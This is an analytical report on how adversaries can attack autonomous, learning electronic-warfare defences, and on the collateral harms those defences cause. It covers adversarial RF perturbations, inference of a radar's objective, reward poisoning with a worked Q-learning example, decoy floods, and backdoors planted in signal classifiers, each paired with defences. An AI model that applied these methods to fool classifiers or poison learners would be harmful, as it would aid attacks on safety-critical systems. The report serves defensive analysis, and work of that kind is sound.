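To plant a false entry in an operator-run threat library, an enemy has to get it past analysts, programmers and testers. With an autonomous defence that learns in use, the enemy has fewer people to get past. Besides the aircraft and its library, the enemy can also attack the model that classifies signals and selects responses, the data engineers used to train it, and the feedback it learns from.

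| | Operator-run defence | Autonomous defence that learns in use |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Crew, aircraft and threat library | The same, plus the model, its training data and its feedback |
| What the attacker must know | Which signals the library contains and how crews respond | How the model responds to signals, or how a similar model does |
| Where the attacker can get in | Antennas, update links, the crew's attention | Antennas, update links, training data, bought-in software, results observed in combat |
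| How fast an attack works | Seconds to confuse a crew, weeks to plant a library entry | Milliseconds to mislead a classifier, perhaps dozens of encounters to corrupt its learning |
| How widely one success spreads | Usually one aircraft | Every aircraft with the same model, or all those that share what they learn |

The times are approximate, and many systems fall between the two columns. For instance, the ALE-47 dispenser's automatic mode follows fixed rules, so it has no learning for an enemy to corrupt.

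### Old weaknesses that shrink

Automation also removes some weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. Human operators lose attention over time, as the volunteers in Mackworth's vigilance experiments did, while software applies the same test to the ten-thousandth signal as to the first. An adversary can't tire the software with false warnings, but can still use them to make the system run out of flares.

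A stolen library is less useful to an enemy if the system varies its responses or works out new ones. A war reserve mode currently gives an enemy an advantage for weeks or months, until the defender's reprogrammers update the library. A system that found a good response within minutes would remove most of that advantage, but nobody has publicly shown that one can do this reliably against a real radar. Fast update links also carry a risk, because they can deliver a corrupted update within minutes.

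### Signals altered to mislead a classifier

A trained classifier divides all possible signals into regions, one for each answer. Some signals lie close to a border, and a small change in the right direction moves them across it. An attacker can compute such a change and transmit it with the signal. Random noise of the same power usually does little harm, because it doesn't push the signal in any particular direction.

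The attacker needs a transmitter within range and some knowledge of the classifier. In a "white-box" attack he has the network's weights, for instance from captured equipment. In a "black-box" attack he has no access to the network, so he builds a substitute and hopes that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the real network.

Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked five networks that detect drones by their radio signals. They aimed to hide one model of drone while the networks still detected three others, so that the defender would not suspect a fault. A separate transmitter repeated a short waveform at about a tenth of the drone's power. In tests on recordings, when the attackers had full knowledge of the network, the detection score for the hidden drone fell from at least 0.90 out of 1 to 0.08 or less. Against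 a network design they had not used to prepare the waveform, it fell to between 0.33 and 0.64. Plain noise of the same power had almost no effect.

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* simulates an attack on a radar that uses a neural network to identify types of jamming so that it can counter them. The attacker slightly alters the jamming so that the network misidentifies it. The researchers, from China's National University of Defense Technology, developed each alteration using one network and tested it on eight others.

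| | Gazit and colleagues | *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real radios in an office, 3 to 7 m apart | Simulation with modelled timing, phase and noise |
| Errors without the attack | Missed 0.2–9.6% of the hidden drone's signals | Misnamed under 2% of jamming signals |
| Errors under attack | Missed 71.5–100% | Misnamed 67% on average |
| What the attacker had | Substitutes of the same designs as the targets, trained on other data | One network of his own and the format of the radar's data |

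The office tests look more successful partly because the attackers knew more and the drones were idling at fixed distances on a known channel. The results also varied with the target. In tests on recordings of another drone, the Mavic Pro, two of the five networks still scored 0.90 or more. In the simulation, alterations prepared on convolutional networks, which respond to local patterns, fooled recurrent networks, which process a signal in sequence, 77% of the time. They fooled transformers, which relate all parts of a signal to one another, only 53% of the time. A defender therefore gains some protection from using a design that the enemy doesn't expect.

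A radio attack is harder than the same attack on a stored file because the attacker controls what he sends and not what arrives. The path through the air delays the alteration, weakens it, adds noise and rotates its phase, the position of the wave in its cycle. For a simple classifier that adds up evidence, the effect of a rotation by angle φ is

effect on arrival = intended effect × cos φ

If the alteration arrives 60 degrees out of phase, half of its effect remains. At 90 degrees it has no effect, and at 180 degrees it pushes the signal in the opposite direction to the one the attacker intended. The radar's waves at 9,611 MHz are about 3.1 cm long, so an error of 1.6 cm in the path length is enough to reverse the effect. The attack is harder against several receivers. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) shows that an alteration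 designed for one receiver's channel affects only that receiver, though an attacker can also design one that works on several.

Attackers can allow for random shifts by preparing an alteration that works on average across many of them. In a simulated jamming attack, the full method, which includes this step, succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard method without it. But the full method needed 0.8 seconds of computing per signal, far too slow to keep up with a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second. The simulation also left out fast-moving platforms and echoes from terrain.

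Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the delay by preparing reusable alterations beforehand. Their purpose was defensive, to hide friendly radio traffic from classifiers that trigger jammers. The effect barely weakened with distance between radios 4 to 16 feet apart, although a cable synchronised the radios' clocks. In simulation, enough added noise made the reusable alterations ineffective. None of these tests involved a moving aircraft or a range of kilometres. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) leaves out the radio channel and adds its alterations directly to the classifier's input, as a worst case. It is sensible to design a defence around that case, though it probably doesn't predict well what an enemy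 will achieve.

Defenders can train the classifier on altered signals, or let it refuse doubtful ones, as in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025). Training with added noise, a method called randomised smoothing, also helps. Smoothing can guarantee the classifier's answer, but only against alterations up to a certain size. The 2020 study of channels therefore overstates the protection when it describes its version as certified, and Sandler and colleagues, who cite it, understate it when they write that no such defence had a theoretical guarantee. A heat sensor is a different kind of protection, because a waveform designed for a radio classifier has no effect on it.

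### Probing for the defender's decision rule

An enemy can learn much about a defence without deceiving it, by repeatedly sending a signal or flying a manoeuvre and recording the response. Crewed defences also reveal information this way. In La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day*, the analyst Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute judged that Russia's air defences had largely "given up their secrets" after years of fighting. Software that always pursues the same objective may reveal more, because its responses follow a pattern that an enemy can work out mathematically.

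Vikram Krishnamurthy, an engineer at Cornell University, has worked out how an adversary can attack a radar that adapts to its targets. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019), he and three colleagues examine whether a target can tell from a radar's behaviour that the radar is maximising some objective, and then estimate that objective. A target that succeeds can predict the radar's next actions, and possibly deceive or jam it.

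The method comes from economics. An economist sees only the changing prices a shopper faces and what the shopper buys on a fixed budget, and asks whether any consistent set of preferences could explain the purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies this to a radar that divides its time among several drones. The drones set the prices by manoeuvring. A drone with a less predictable path has a lower price, and the radar has reason to give it more attention. The purchases are the shares of time the radar spends on each drone, which the drones can estimate with their own receivers.

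With two drones and two periods, the check is simple enough to do by hand. The prices below are illustrative, and the radar has a budget of 1 in each period.

| | Prices of drones 1 and 2 | Radar A's time on each | Radar B's time on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Period 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 |

In period 1, radar B's later choice would have come to 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, which was within its limit. The radar chose something else, so its first choice must rank higher on its objective. In period 2, the first choice would also have come to 0.8, so the second must rank higher. No single objective fits both choices. Radar A passes the test because each of its choices would have come to 1.4 in the other period, which was over the limit.

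For longer records, a result called Afriat's theorem replaces the hand check. The radar's behaviour fits some objective exactly when there are numbers u and λ, one of each per period and every λ above zero, such that for every pair of periods s and k

u(s) − u(k) − λ(k) × α(k) · (β(s) − β(k)) ≤ 0

Here α(k) is the list of prices in period k and β(k) is the radar's choice. The dot means multiplying each price by the matching entry and adding the products. The number u(k) is the value of that choice to the radar, and λ(k) is the value of a little more budget. With 50 periods, this gives 2,500 conditions on 100 unknowns, which a computer can solve easily. The solution also gives a family of possible objectives, which the attacker can use to work out the range of likely responses to a new manoeuvre.

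A radar can pass the test without optimising anything. Two periods are very weak evidence, and many unsystematic radars would behave like radar A. The basic version also assumes that the drones measure the radar's choices perfectly and that the radar's objective doesn't change. Krishnamurthy extends the test to noisy measurements and to manoeuvres chosen to make it more informative. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) deals with radars that pursue several tasks at once. *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-adversarial systems* (2026) covers how to estimate what an opponent's system has inferred about the observer. These works are mostly theory and simulation, and none reports a trial against a military radar.

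This research studies targets that probe radars, but a radar could probe an aircraft's defence in a similar way, by transmitting briefly and recording which countermeasure follows. Liu and colleagues simulated something close to this, a radar that learned within seconds to predict a jammer's moves. Their proven upper limit on the radar's losses grows with the square root of the number of recent histories that the jammer's rule distinguishes, so a jammer with a longer memory should be harder to learn.

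A defender can also hide the objective by choosing slightly worse responses on purpose. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2021), in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?*, start from the margin by which the radar's true objective passes Afriat's test. A large margin puts the true objective near the middle of the attacker's family of candidates, where a sensible attacker would look for it. The radar therefore searches for the smallest change in its behaviour that brings the margin close to zero, which moves the true objective to the edge of the family. Krishnamurthy writes the requirement as

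new margin ≤ (1 − η) × old margin

where η runs from 0 for no hiding to 1 for the most. The cost depends on the objective. In simulations with 50 probes, Pattanayak and colleagues found that one objective needed changes roughly ten times as large as another for the same degree of hiding.

They left open what happens if the attacker knows that the radar is hiding something. Also, if an aircraft always answers a certain signal with the same jamming, the enemy can record the pair without having to work out the aircraft's objective. Choosing at random among responses that work about equally well would help against this. So would keeping some responses in reserve for wartime, as Russia seems to have done with the SA-20's signals.

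### False feedback and corrupted learning

A system that learns in the field judges its countermeasures largely by how the enemy reacts, so the enemy can mislead it by faking those reactions. The enemy can do this without access to the aircraft's computer, using one radar that the aircraft can observe to simulate a lost track and another sensor to keep following the aircraft.

In an abstract example, a system chooses between two countermeasures. The strong one works 70% of the time and has a learned value of 0.7. The weak one works 20% of the time and has a value of 0.2. After each use, the system moves the value a tenth of the way towards the result it observed, 1 for success and 0 for failure, a simplified form of the Q-learning update:

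new value = old value + 0.1 × (result − old value)

Whenever the aircraft tries the weak countermeasure, the enemy behaves as if it had succeeded.

| Apparent successes in a row | Learned value of the weak countermeasure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.72 |

After ten trials, the system prefers the countermeasure that fails four times out of five. The enemy can then stop pretending that it works and fire. One observed failure would lower the value the system assigns to this countermeasure to 0.65 and restore the correct ranking, but the aircraft may not survive that failure.

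How long the ten trials take depends on how often the system experiments. If it tries the weak countermeasure in one encounter out of twenty, the enemy has to keep up the pretence for about 200 encounters and give up shots to do so. Twenty drones that pool their results might have that many encounters in a single day. Slower learning also helps the defender. Moving the value by a hundredth each time would raise the number of trials from 10 to 98, but the system would learn from genuine results just as slowly.

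The closest published case is a simulation in which the learner is a jammer. In *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018), the jammer observes a radio transmitter and learns to predict which transmissions will succeed. Jamming those cut the transmitter's throughput from 0.766 packets per time slot to 0.050. The transmitter then made deliberate mistakes, sending when the channel was busy or staying silent when it was free, so that the jammer trained on misleading data. It made these mistakes when its own classifier was most confident, which misled the jammer most for the fewest lost transmissions. Throughput recovered to 0.216. A simpler jammer that only reacted to sensed signal strength, without learning, had held throughput to 0.140, so after the deception the learning jammer was less effective than the simpler one.

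Computer scientists call the general problem reward poisoning. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) proved in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* that the attack is impossible if the attacker can't change each reward by at least a certain amount. The example above has a similar limit. If the enemy could shift the average observed result of either countermeasure by at most 0.2, the weak one would rise no higher than 0.4 and the strong one would fall no lower than 0.5, so the strong one would still look better. The paper also shows that the attack becomes feasible above a second, higher limit, and that attackers who adjust to the learner's progress can need far fewer steps than those who follow a fixed plan.

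In two 2026 studies of learning radio controllers, the attacker chooses when to strike. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), the attacker waits until the controller is doing well, then reverses the sign of its reward or scales it down, so that good actions look harmful. In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) used the disagreement between the learner's own estimates to time their attack, which did more damage than attacks at regular intervals. Both studies let the attacker alter the reward directly, and the first also assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. These results probably exaggerate the danger to an aircraft, because a radar crew can only fake a reaction and hope that the aircraft interprets it as intended.

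The best defence is feedback that is hard to fake. If a second sensor exposed three-quarters of the false successes in the example, the weak countermeasure's value would average about 0.4 and usually stay well below 0.7. Engineers can also limit how far combat experience can move a value from its tested level. Or they can let aircraft record in flight and learn only after people have reviewed the recordings, which restores much of the old protection and delay.

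### Floods of decoys

An attacker needs to know almost nothing about the defence to use decoys, which only have to resemble a real threat closely enough to draw a response. A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman quoted in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine* (Romanenko, 2025) said that about half of the drones Russia launched at Ukraine in February 2025 were decoys meant to overwhelm air defences and draw expensive missiles. By October he put the share at 40% and warned that some decoys carry explosives (Censor.NET, *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks*). *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* counts at least 57,549 long-range drones launched at Ukraine between January and October 2026, about 190 a day.

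Automation speeds up decisions because an operator no longer has to approve each response, but it doesn't add flares, transmitter power or missiles. Suppose a defence faces 10 real drones and can make 20 responses. In the "sorted" column below, a classifier correctly dismisses 80% of the decoys and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real drones. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Decoys | Chance that a real drone gets a response, unsorted | Sorted |
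|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 95% |
| 200 | 10% | 38% |

Sorting real threats from decoys helps the defence greatly, but an attacker with cheap decoys can undo much of that benefit by sending more of them. An automatic system that doesn't track its remaining stock could do worse than a crew, because it would use up everything on the first 20 arrivals within seconds.

Decoys also reveal the defender's positions, because jammers and searching radars have to transmit, and the enemy can locate them when they do. Adevărul's *O nouă provocare pentru apărarea antiaeriană ucraineană* describes the Gerbera, a cheap Russian foam drone that serves as a decoy and also gathers electronic intelligence, including the locations of air-defence systems. Ukraine uses decoys in a similar way. Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy* relays a CNN report in which a Ukrainian commander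 described sending hundreds of them. Some newer ones look like cruise missiles on radar, and planners hope that Russian systems will switch on repeatedly and give their positions away. Decoys can therefore also serve as probes, since the enemy can learn something about the defender's rule from every response.

Most of this evidence comes from the warring sides and concerns defences that fire missiles. It shows that attackers routinely send large numbers of decoys, but not how an autonomous jammer would cope with them. The success figures are also hard to interpret. Romanenko reports that 204 of 208 drones failed to reach their targets one night, but the total included decoys meant to waste the defender's missiles.

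Jammers have an advantage here because one transmission can affect several drones and power does not run out as missiles do. A defender can ration responses according to the remaining stock, divide targets among several platforms, and compare radio signals with what cameras or heat sensors detect. Sometimes the best response is to stay silent or change course, but a system will choose these only if its designers included them as options and scored them fairly.

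### Tampering before delivery

An enemy with access to the supply chain can corrupt a model before it reaches an aircraft. One method is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a signal contains a certain trigger. To plant it, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples and gives them a false label. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label, but behaves normally until somebody transmits the trigger.

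In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) simulated a backdoor attack on a classifier of 11 kinds of modulation. Their trigger was a slight distortion from a transmitter's amplifier, which enters the training data as part of the received signal. With 5% of the training signals poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB. Two earlier methods had to poison 12% and 15% of the signals for the same result. The attacker also had to falsify labels, which is normally impossible for an enemy who can only transmit. But a system that labels its own recordings and learns from them might apply the false label itself.

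Few developers build every part of a model, so an adversary can compromise a part they get from someone else. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes planting a backdoor in a general-purpose model, and classifiers that other people later build on it inherit the weakness. *(A)iSpy* (2026) targets the training software. A compromised component detects the attacker's marked examples and amplifies their effect, so the backdoor works with almost no poisoned data, and an inspector who checked only the data would find very little wrong.

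Ordinary testing also does little to reveal a backdoor, because even a million test signals will give normal results if none contains the trigger. An analyst can't find a backdoor by reading the model, the way he might find a tampered entry by reading a library.

Researchers have proposed several defences against backdoors. One is to group the network's internal responses to training examples and look for an odd cluster. Another is to remove parts of the network that are inactive on clean signals. A third is to disturb an incoming signal and check whether the network's output changes. The output for an ordinary signal should vary, so a signal that keeps producing the same output may contain a trigger. Salmi and Bogucka report that the defences they tried failed against their attack.

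The remaining defence is to control where models and data come from. A digital signature shows that a file came from the right office and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the office's own data and software were free of tampering. A force can train a second model with different data and tools and compare the two, so an attacker would have to corrupt both. It can also load an update onto a few aircraft first and keep the previous version ready. The US Air Force wants three-hour updates, so without these precautions a single corrupted file could reach the whole fleet within hours.

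### Provoked incidents

In some attacks the enemy wants the defence to work as designed. A system that automatically jams anything resembling a missile radar lets an enemy choose where it jams. If he imitates such a radar near an ally's airport, the response may disrupt the airport's communications, and the ally will blame the defender. Unlike accidental interference, this is planned, so the enemy can time it for the worst moment.

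Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon in 2026 whether it had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit incidents with autonomous weapons and so undermine American basing and overflight rights. He sent his questions, with a deadline of 26 June, after President Trump ordered a rapid revision of Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. The question concerns autonomous weapons in general and is not evidence that anyone has tried this, but the motive is plausible. An American aircraft can operate from a host country only as long as that country's government agrees, so an incident that led the government to withdraw its consent could do more damage than the loss of the aircraft.

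An adversary can provoke a human operator too, but the operator may wonder why a missile radar has suddenly appeared beside an airport and call someone before responding. An autonomous system needs that knowledge in advance, as a map, a list of protected frequencies or a rule that requires approval outside a combat zone. An adversary who has learned the decision rule by probing can provoke the system more easily, because he knows which signal will draw which response.

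Designers can reduce the danger by making the automatic response harmless wherever the evidence is weak. An aircraft that only reroutes around a false radar gives the enemy no incident to exploit. If the aircraft does jam, a recording of the signal that triggered it could help show that somebody staged the encounter. But to convince an ally, the defender might have to release details of the signal and of how the aircraft identified it, which would also help the enemy stage another encounter.

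## Harm without an attack: interference, diverted weapons and shared errors

An automatic jammer can disrupt an ally's airport even if no enemy has set up a false radar nearby. A friendly ship's decoy might trigger the jammer, the jamming signal might travel too far, or every copy of the jammer's classifier might make the same mistake. Equipment can work roughly as its designers intended and still harm something they did not consider. The best-documented cases involve human orders and fixed rules, not learning systems. They show what kinds of harm to expect, but not how often a learning system would cause them.

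### Friendly decoys that look like targets

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces with the frigate USS Jarrett nearby. Jarrett carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships use as a last resort against missiles. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires at a target without anyone's approval. When Missouri released chaff, Jarrett's gun fired a burst at it, and a few rounds hit Missouri, two to three miles away.

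Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. Three bounced off, and the other went through thin metal and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. The US Department of Defense's official account, *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, says the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. That conflicts with citing the case as an example of an automatic weapon working as designed. Chaff drifts on the wind, and a gun meant for fast missiles should not fire at it.

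The Pentagon places the burst during a real missile attack before dawn. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it that afternoon, after a British destroyer saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned of a missile. Missouri's chaff fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun, already on automatic, locked on to it. If The War Zone's account is right, there was no missile, and the gun fired at decoys launched in response to a human false alarm.

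Automatic mode made the accident more likely, because nobody on Jarrett had to confirm that the target was a missile. But the crew had a good reason to use it, because a missile left little time to respond. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)* gives the speed of the missile fired that morning as 605 knots, or a nautical mile every six seconds. A fixed limit on the gun might have been a better safeguard than an operator. From two or three miles away, a battleship 270 metres long takes up about 4 degrees of the horizon at most, and engineers could block the gun from firing in that direction. The block would need the battleship's current position, and it would leave a narrow gap in the defence against a missile coming from behind her.

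People have made a similar mistake. In May 1982, during the Falklands War, six Sea Dart missiles from the British carrier HMS Invincible exploded close to the flagship, HMS Hermes. Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*, concludes that Invincible had probably fired at Hermes's chaff.

### Where a deflected missile goes

Invincible fired those missiles during an attack that destroyed another ship, the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, and killed twelve people. Two Argentine jets had launched Exocets, missiles that fly a preset course and then switch on a radar seeker to find a target. The frigate HMS Ambuscade and Hermes both fired chaff to give the seekers something else to lock on to. But after a missile flies through a chaff cloud, its seeker searches again, and the two Exocets locked on to Atlantic Conveyor. She was carrying helicopters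 and, according to the official despatch in The London Gazette, equipment for a forward airstrip.

A defence minister confirmed to the British Parliament that the fleet had fired chaff, and that the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" and locked on to Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). The chaff therefore protected the ships that used it. Atlantic Conveyor had none because the British had no time to fit launchers when they converted her for the war.

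Brooks, who served on Atlantic Conveyor as an officer, found in the board of inquiry's report that Hermes had also ordered her to turn. The agreed plan was for her to point her stern at any missiles, since a ship reflects less radar end-on. The Exocets were coming from a bearing of 310 degrees, so she should have steered the opposite way, 130 degrees. Hermes ordered 040, at right angles to the missiles' approach, which exposed Atlantic Conveyor's whole side. Brooks suspects the message was garbled, because a turn of 40 degrees to port from her existing heading of 170 would have put her on 130. That is a guess, and his reconstruction relies partly on memories he collected decades later, but the order itself is better supported because it comes from the inquiry.

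People gave that order and fired the chaff, and the missiles followed fixed rules. Software that calculated a heading for every ship might well have avoided the mix-up. It could also make such a loss likelier if it scores a response only by whether its own ship survives. In this illustration, a warship can place its chaff in two positions:

| Chaff position | Chance the warship is hit | Chance a nearby merchant ship is hit | Expected hits |
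|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5% | 40% | 0.45 |
| South | 10% | 5% | 0.15 |

A system that counts only hits on the warship chooses north, even though this gives three times as many expected hits overall as south. To choose south, it needs the merchant ship's position and must count hits on her too. Automation also gives nearby ships less time to react. Ambuscade detected the Exocets 22 miles away. They were travelling at about ten miles a minute, so the fleet had about two minutes to pass orders. An automatic launcher could fire its decoys before anyone had warned the merchant ship.

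### Drones that jamming sends across a border

Electronic defence also deflects drones, which can fly on for hours afterwards. In March and April 2026, four Ukrainian military drones came down in south-eastern Finland. Investigators reported in September that Ukraine had not aimed them at Finland. Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* reports that strong jamming of satellite navigation (GPS and similar systems) over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course. All four carried explosives. According to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026), only one exploded when it crashed, and nobody was hurt.

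A drone that loses its satellite position and only holds a compass heading cannot correct for a crosswind. A crosswind of 10 metres a second carries it 36 km sideways in an hour. Better drones measure their own movements and drift less, but their errors also grow until they get another position fix.

The drones were flying towards Russian ports, and the head of Finnish military intelligence said that Russia was countering such attacks with GPS jamming (Daily Sabah's *Finland warns of rising risk of drones drifting from Ukraine war*). Around ten drones may also have violated Estonian airspace by the end of March (European Pravda's *Finnish security service*, 2026). In May, a drone crashed near an oil storage site in Latvia, and the political crisis that followed ended with the prime minister announcing her resignation. A few days later a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over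 Estonia, so Russian jamming had apparently led another country's defences to fire.

Ukrainian officials claim that Russia redirects the drones on purpose, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*. That would make these cases deliberate provocation, but the Finnish findings can be explained without it. A defender who jams navigation around a port wants the drones to miss, and some will miss by a long way. Jamming that only blocks satellite signals gives little control over where a drone goes next. Steering one would require false navigation signals, which are harder to produce convincingly.

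A jammer left switched on can do all this, so these cases don't show anything about learning systems. Learning could still make diversions more common. If a system protecting a port detects a drone turning away, it will probably record a success, because its sensors can't detect the crash an hour later in another country. It will then favour the response it used. To prevent this, engineers would have to lower the system's score when other reports reveal a diversion, or forbid responses likely to push drones towards a border.

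### Interference with civilian and friendly receivers

Jamming also affects receivers that nobody aimed it at, and satellite navigation is especially easy to disrupt because its signals are so weak. A navigation satellite is about 20,000 km away. If a jammer 20 km away transmits with the same power through a similar antenna, its signal arrives stronger by a factor of

(20,000 / 20)² = 1,000,000

Height makes the problem worse. An airliner at 10 km is in the line of sight of ground transmitters up to about 360 km away, while hills and the curve of the Earth shield a phone in the street from most of them. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications regulator, recorded more interference in spring 2026 than before (*Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, 2026). The difference in height probably explains why satellite-navigation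 interference affected aviation around the clock across southern and central Finland, while disruption to mobile networks stayed in the south-east, near the Russian border. The National Land Survey of Finland calls jamming commonplace in the east of the country, where it disrupts air traffic and business. Airliners have other ways to navigate, so losing the satellite signal seldom endangers a flight by itself, but it leaves the crew with one fewer way to catch an error.

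Automation can widen this harm by raising a jammer's transmission power. Quadrupling the power doubles the jammer's range and quadruples the area it covers, if hills and the horizon are not in the way. A system whose score does not count disruption to civilians may raise its power to be more certain of success, which disrupts civilians over a proportionally larger area.

Limits on each jammer may not be enough either. Suppose an airport's receiver fails when interference reaches 1 unit, and ten jamming drones are each limited to contributing 0.2 units. If all ten transmit at their limit, they produce 2 units, twice the level at which the receiver fails. The limit has to apply to the whole group, so somebody has to track what the group is transmitting.

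### Project Spectrum Strike

Militaries try to prevent such conflicts by approving transmissions in advance. In the United States, permission to use a frequency can take 75 to 180 days, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Project Spectrum Strike*. The unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, describes the process as manual, sequential and paper-based, and warns that it delays new equipment and raises the risk of forces interfering with their own side. In June 2026 the unit opened a $2 million competition for software to cut approval time to less than five days.

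The software has to read the technical forms that describe a radio or jammer, check the request against the rules of several agencies and model how far the signal will travel. The model must include terrain and the combined interference from many transmitters, which is the problem with the ten drones. Routine, low-risk requests can then go through almost automatically, while the software flags dangerous ones for a person. The last round called for a demonstration with simulated data for an Army brigade at Fort Carson, Colorado. In September Xtremis (2026) announced that its product, spectrumOS, had won. Later that month, in a memo on fielding counter-drone equipment faster, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to support the project, according to ExecutiveGov. He also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.

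By far the hardest requirement to meet is that the software must miss no case of critical interference with flight safety or satellite navigation. No trial can prove a miss rate of zero. Even 300 dangerous requests without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. A developer could make misses very rare by flagging nearly everything, but that would bring back the queue for human review. The requirement is a sensible goal, but buyers still need to ask how many dangerous requests the trials included and how many harmless ones the product held up.

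Spectrum Strike also takes days to approve transmissions, so it can't supervise an adaptive jammer from pulse to pulse. It could supply the list of protected frequencies and power limits that engineers load into the jammer beforehand.

### Ten defences with one fault

A program that checks requests for every unit can also repeat the same mistake across all of them. The Pentagon is standardising its counter-drone defences in a similar way. In March 2026 it chose a single command program, Anduril's Lattice, to which different sensors and countermeasures can connect, according to PJ Media's *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System* (2026), which quotes the official release. Common command software makes it easier to share warnings, such as a notice that a ship is about to release chaff, and to send one correction to every site. An error could spread the same way, although sites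 that share command software do not necessarily use the same classifier.

Suppose ten drones with automatic jammers pass a harmless harbour radar, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a missile radar and jamming it. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one drone jams the radar, but only about a 1 in 10 trillion chance that all ten do. If the mistakes all come from one shared fault, either every drone jams the radar or none does, and the chance that all ten jam it is 5%.

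| | Average number that jam | Chance that at least one jams | Chance that all ten jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0.5 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| One shared fault | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| A tenth of each drone's risk is shared | 0.5 | 37% | 0.5% |

The average is the same in every row, so testing one drone at a time would not reveal the difference. Sharing a fault makes a trip with no jamming more likely, so ten identical drones are the safer choice if one jammer is enough to disrupt the harbour. They are far more dangerous if the damage grows steeply when all of them jam together, or if the fault makes ten ships miss the same missile. The last row is probably closest to real equipment, and even that small amount of sharing raises the chance of all ten failing from practically nothing to 1 in 200.

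Comparing the results from copies of a classifier is also a poor way to catch errors, much like repeating a test with a single classifier. Even if three drones must agree before any of them jams, a shared fault keeps the error rate at 5%, and the operator sees the same error confirmed three times.

Systems that do not learn can still share faults. The IFF fault on the USS Gettysburg was in software and affected other ships, according to Navy officials, and a signal missing from a threat library is missing for every aircraft that uses that library. Crews who trained together can also share bad habits, though they are less alike than copies of a program. Field learning could raise or lower the risk of shared faults. Drones that each learn from their own flights will gradually come to make different mistakes, while drones that pool their experience will keep making the same ones, although one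 correction can then fix them all.

### Defences that keep reacting to each other

Jarrett's gun reacted to Missouri's chaff, but Missouri did not fire back, so the exchange ended there. Two automatic systems that both respond could continue. Suppose two friendly jammers each mistake the other for an enemy and adjust their power in steps:

new power = 1 watt + k × the other jammer's last power

Here k is how strongly each jammer reacts. If k is 0.5, both settle at 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 watts, which is wasteful but stable. If k is 1.2, the powers go 1, 2.2, 3.6, 5.4 and upward until both jammers reach a 100-watt limit at the seventeenth step. At a thousand adjustments a second, this takes 17 thousandths of a second. Two operators adjusting their equipment every ten seconds would need nearly three minutes, and one would probably call the other before then. Automation makes this failure much faster,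 and also more likely if nobody has a chance to interrupt it.

Loops can also form when radios change frequency. Two friendly radios that interfere on channel 1 may both move to channel 2, interfere again and both move back. Engineers can break this loop by having each radio move with a probability of one half. Each round then has an even chance that only one radio moves, so on average they separate after two rounds. To prevent power loops, engineers can keep k below 1, set a hard limit on power or have friendly jammers identify themselves to one another.

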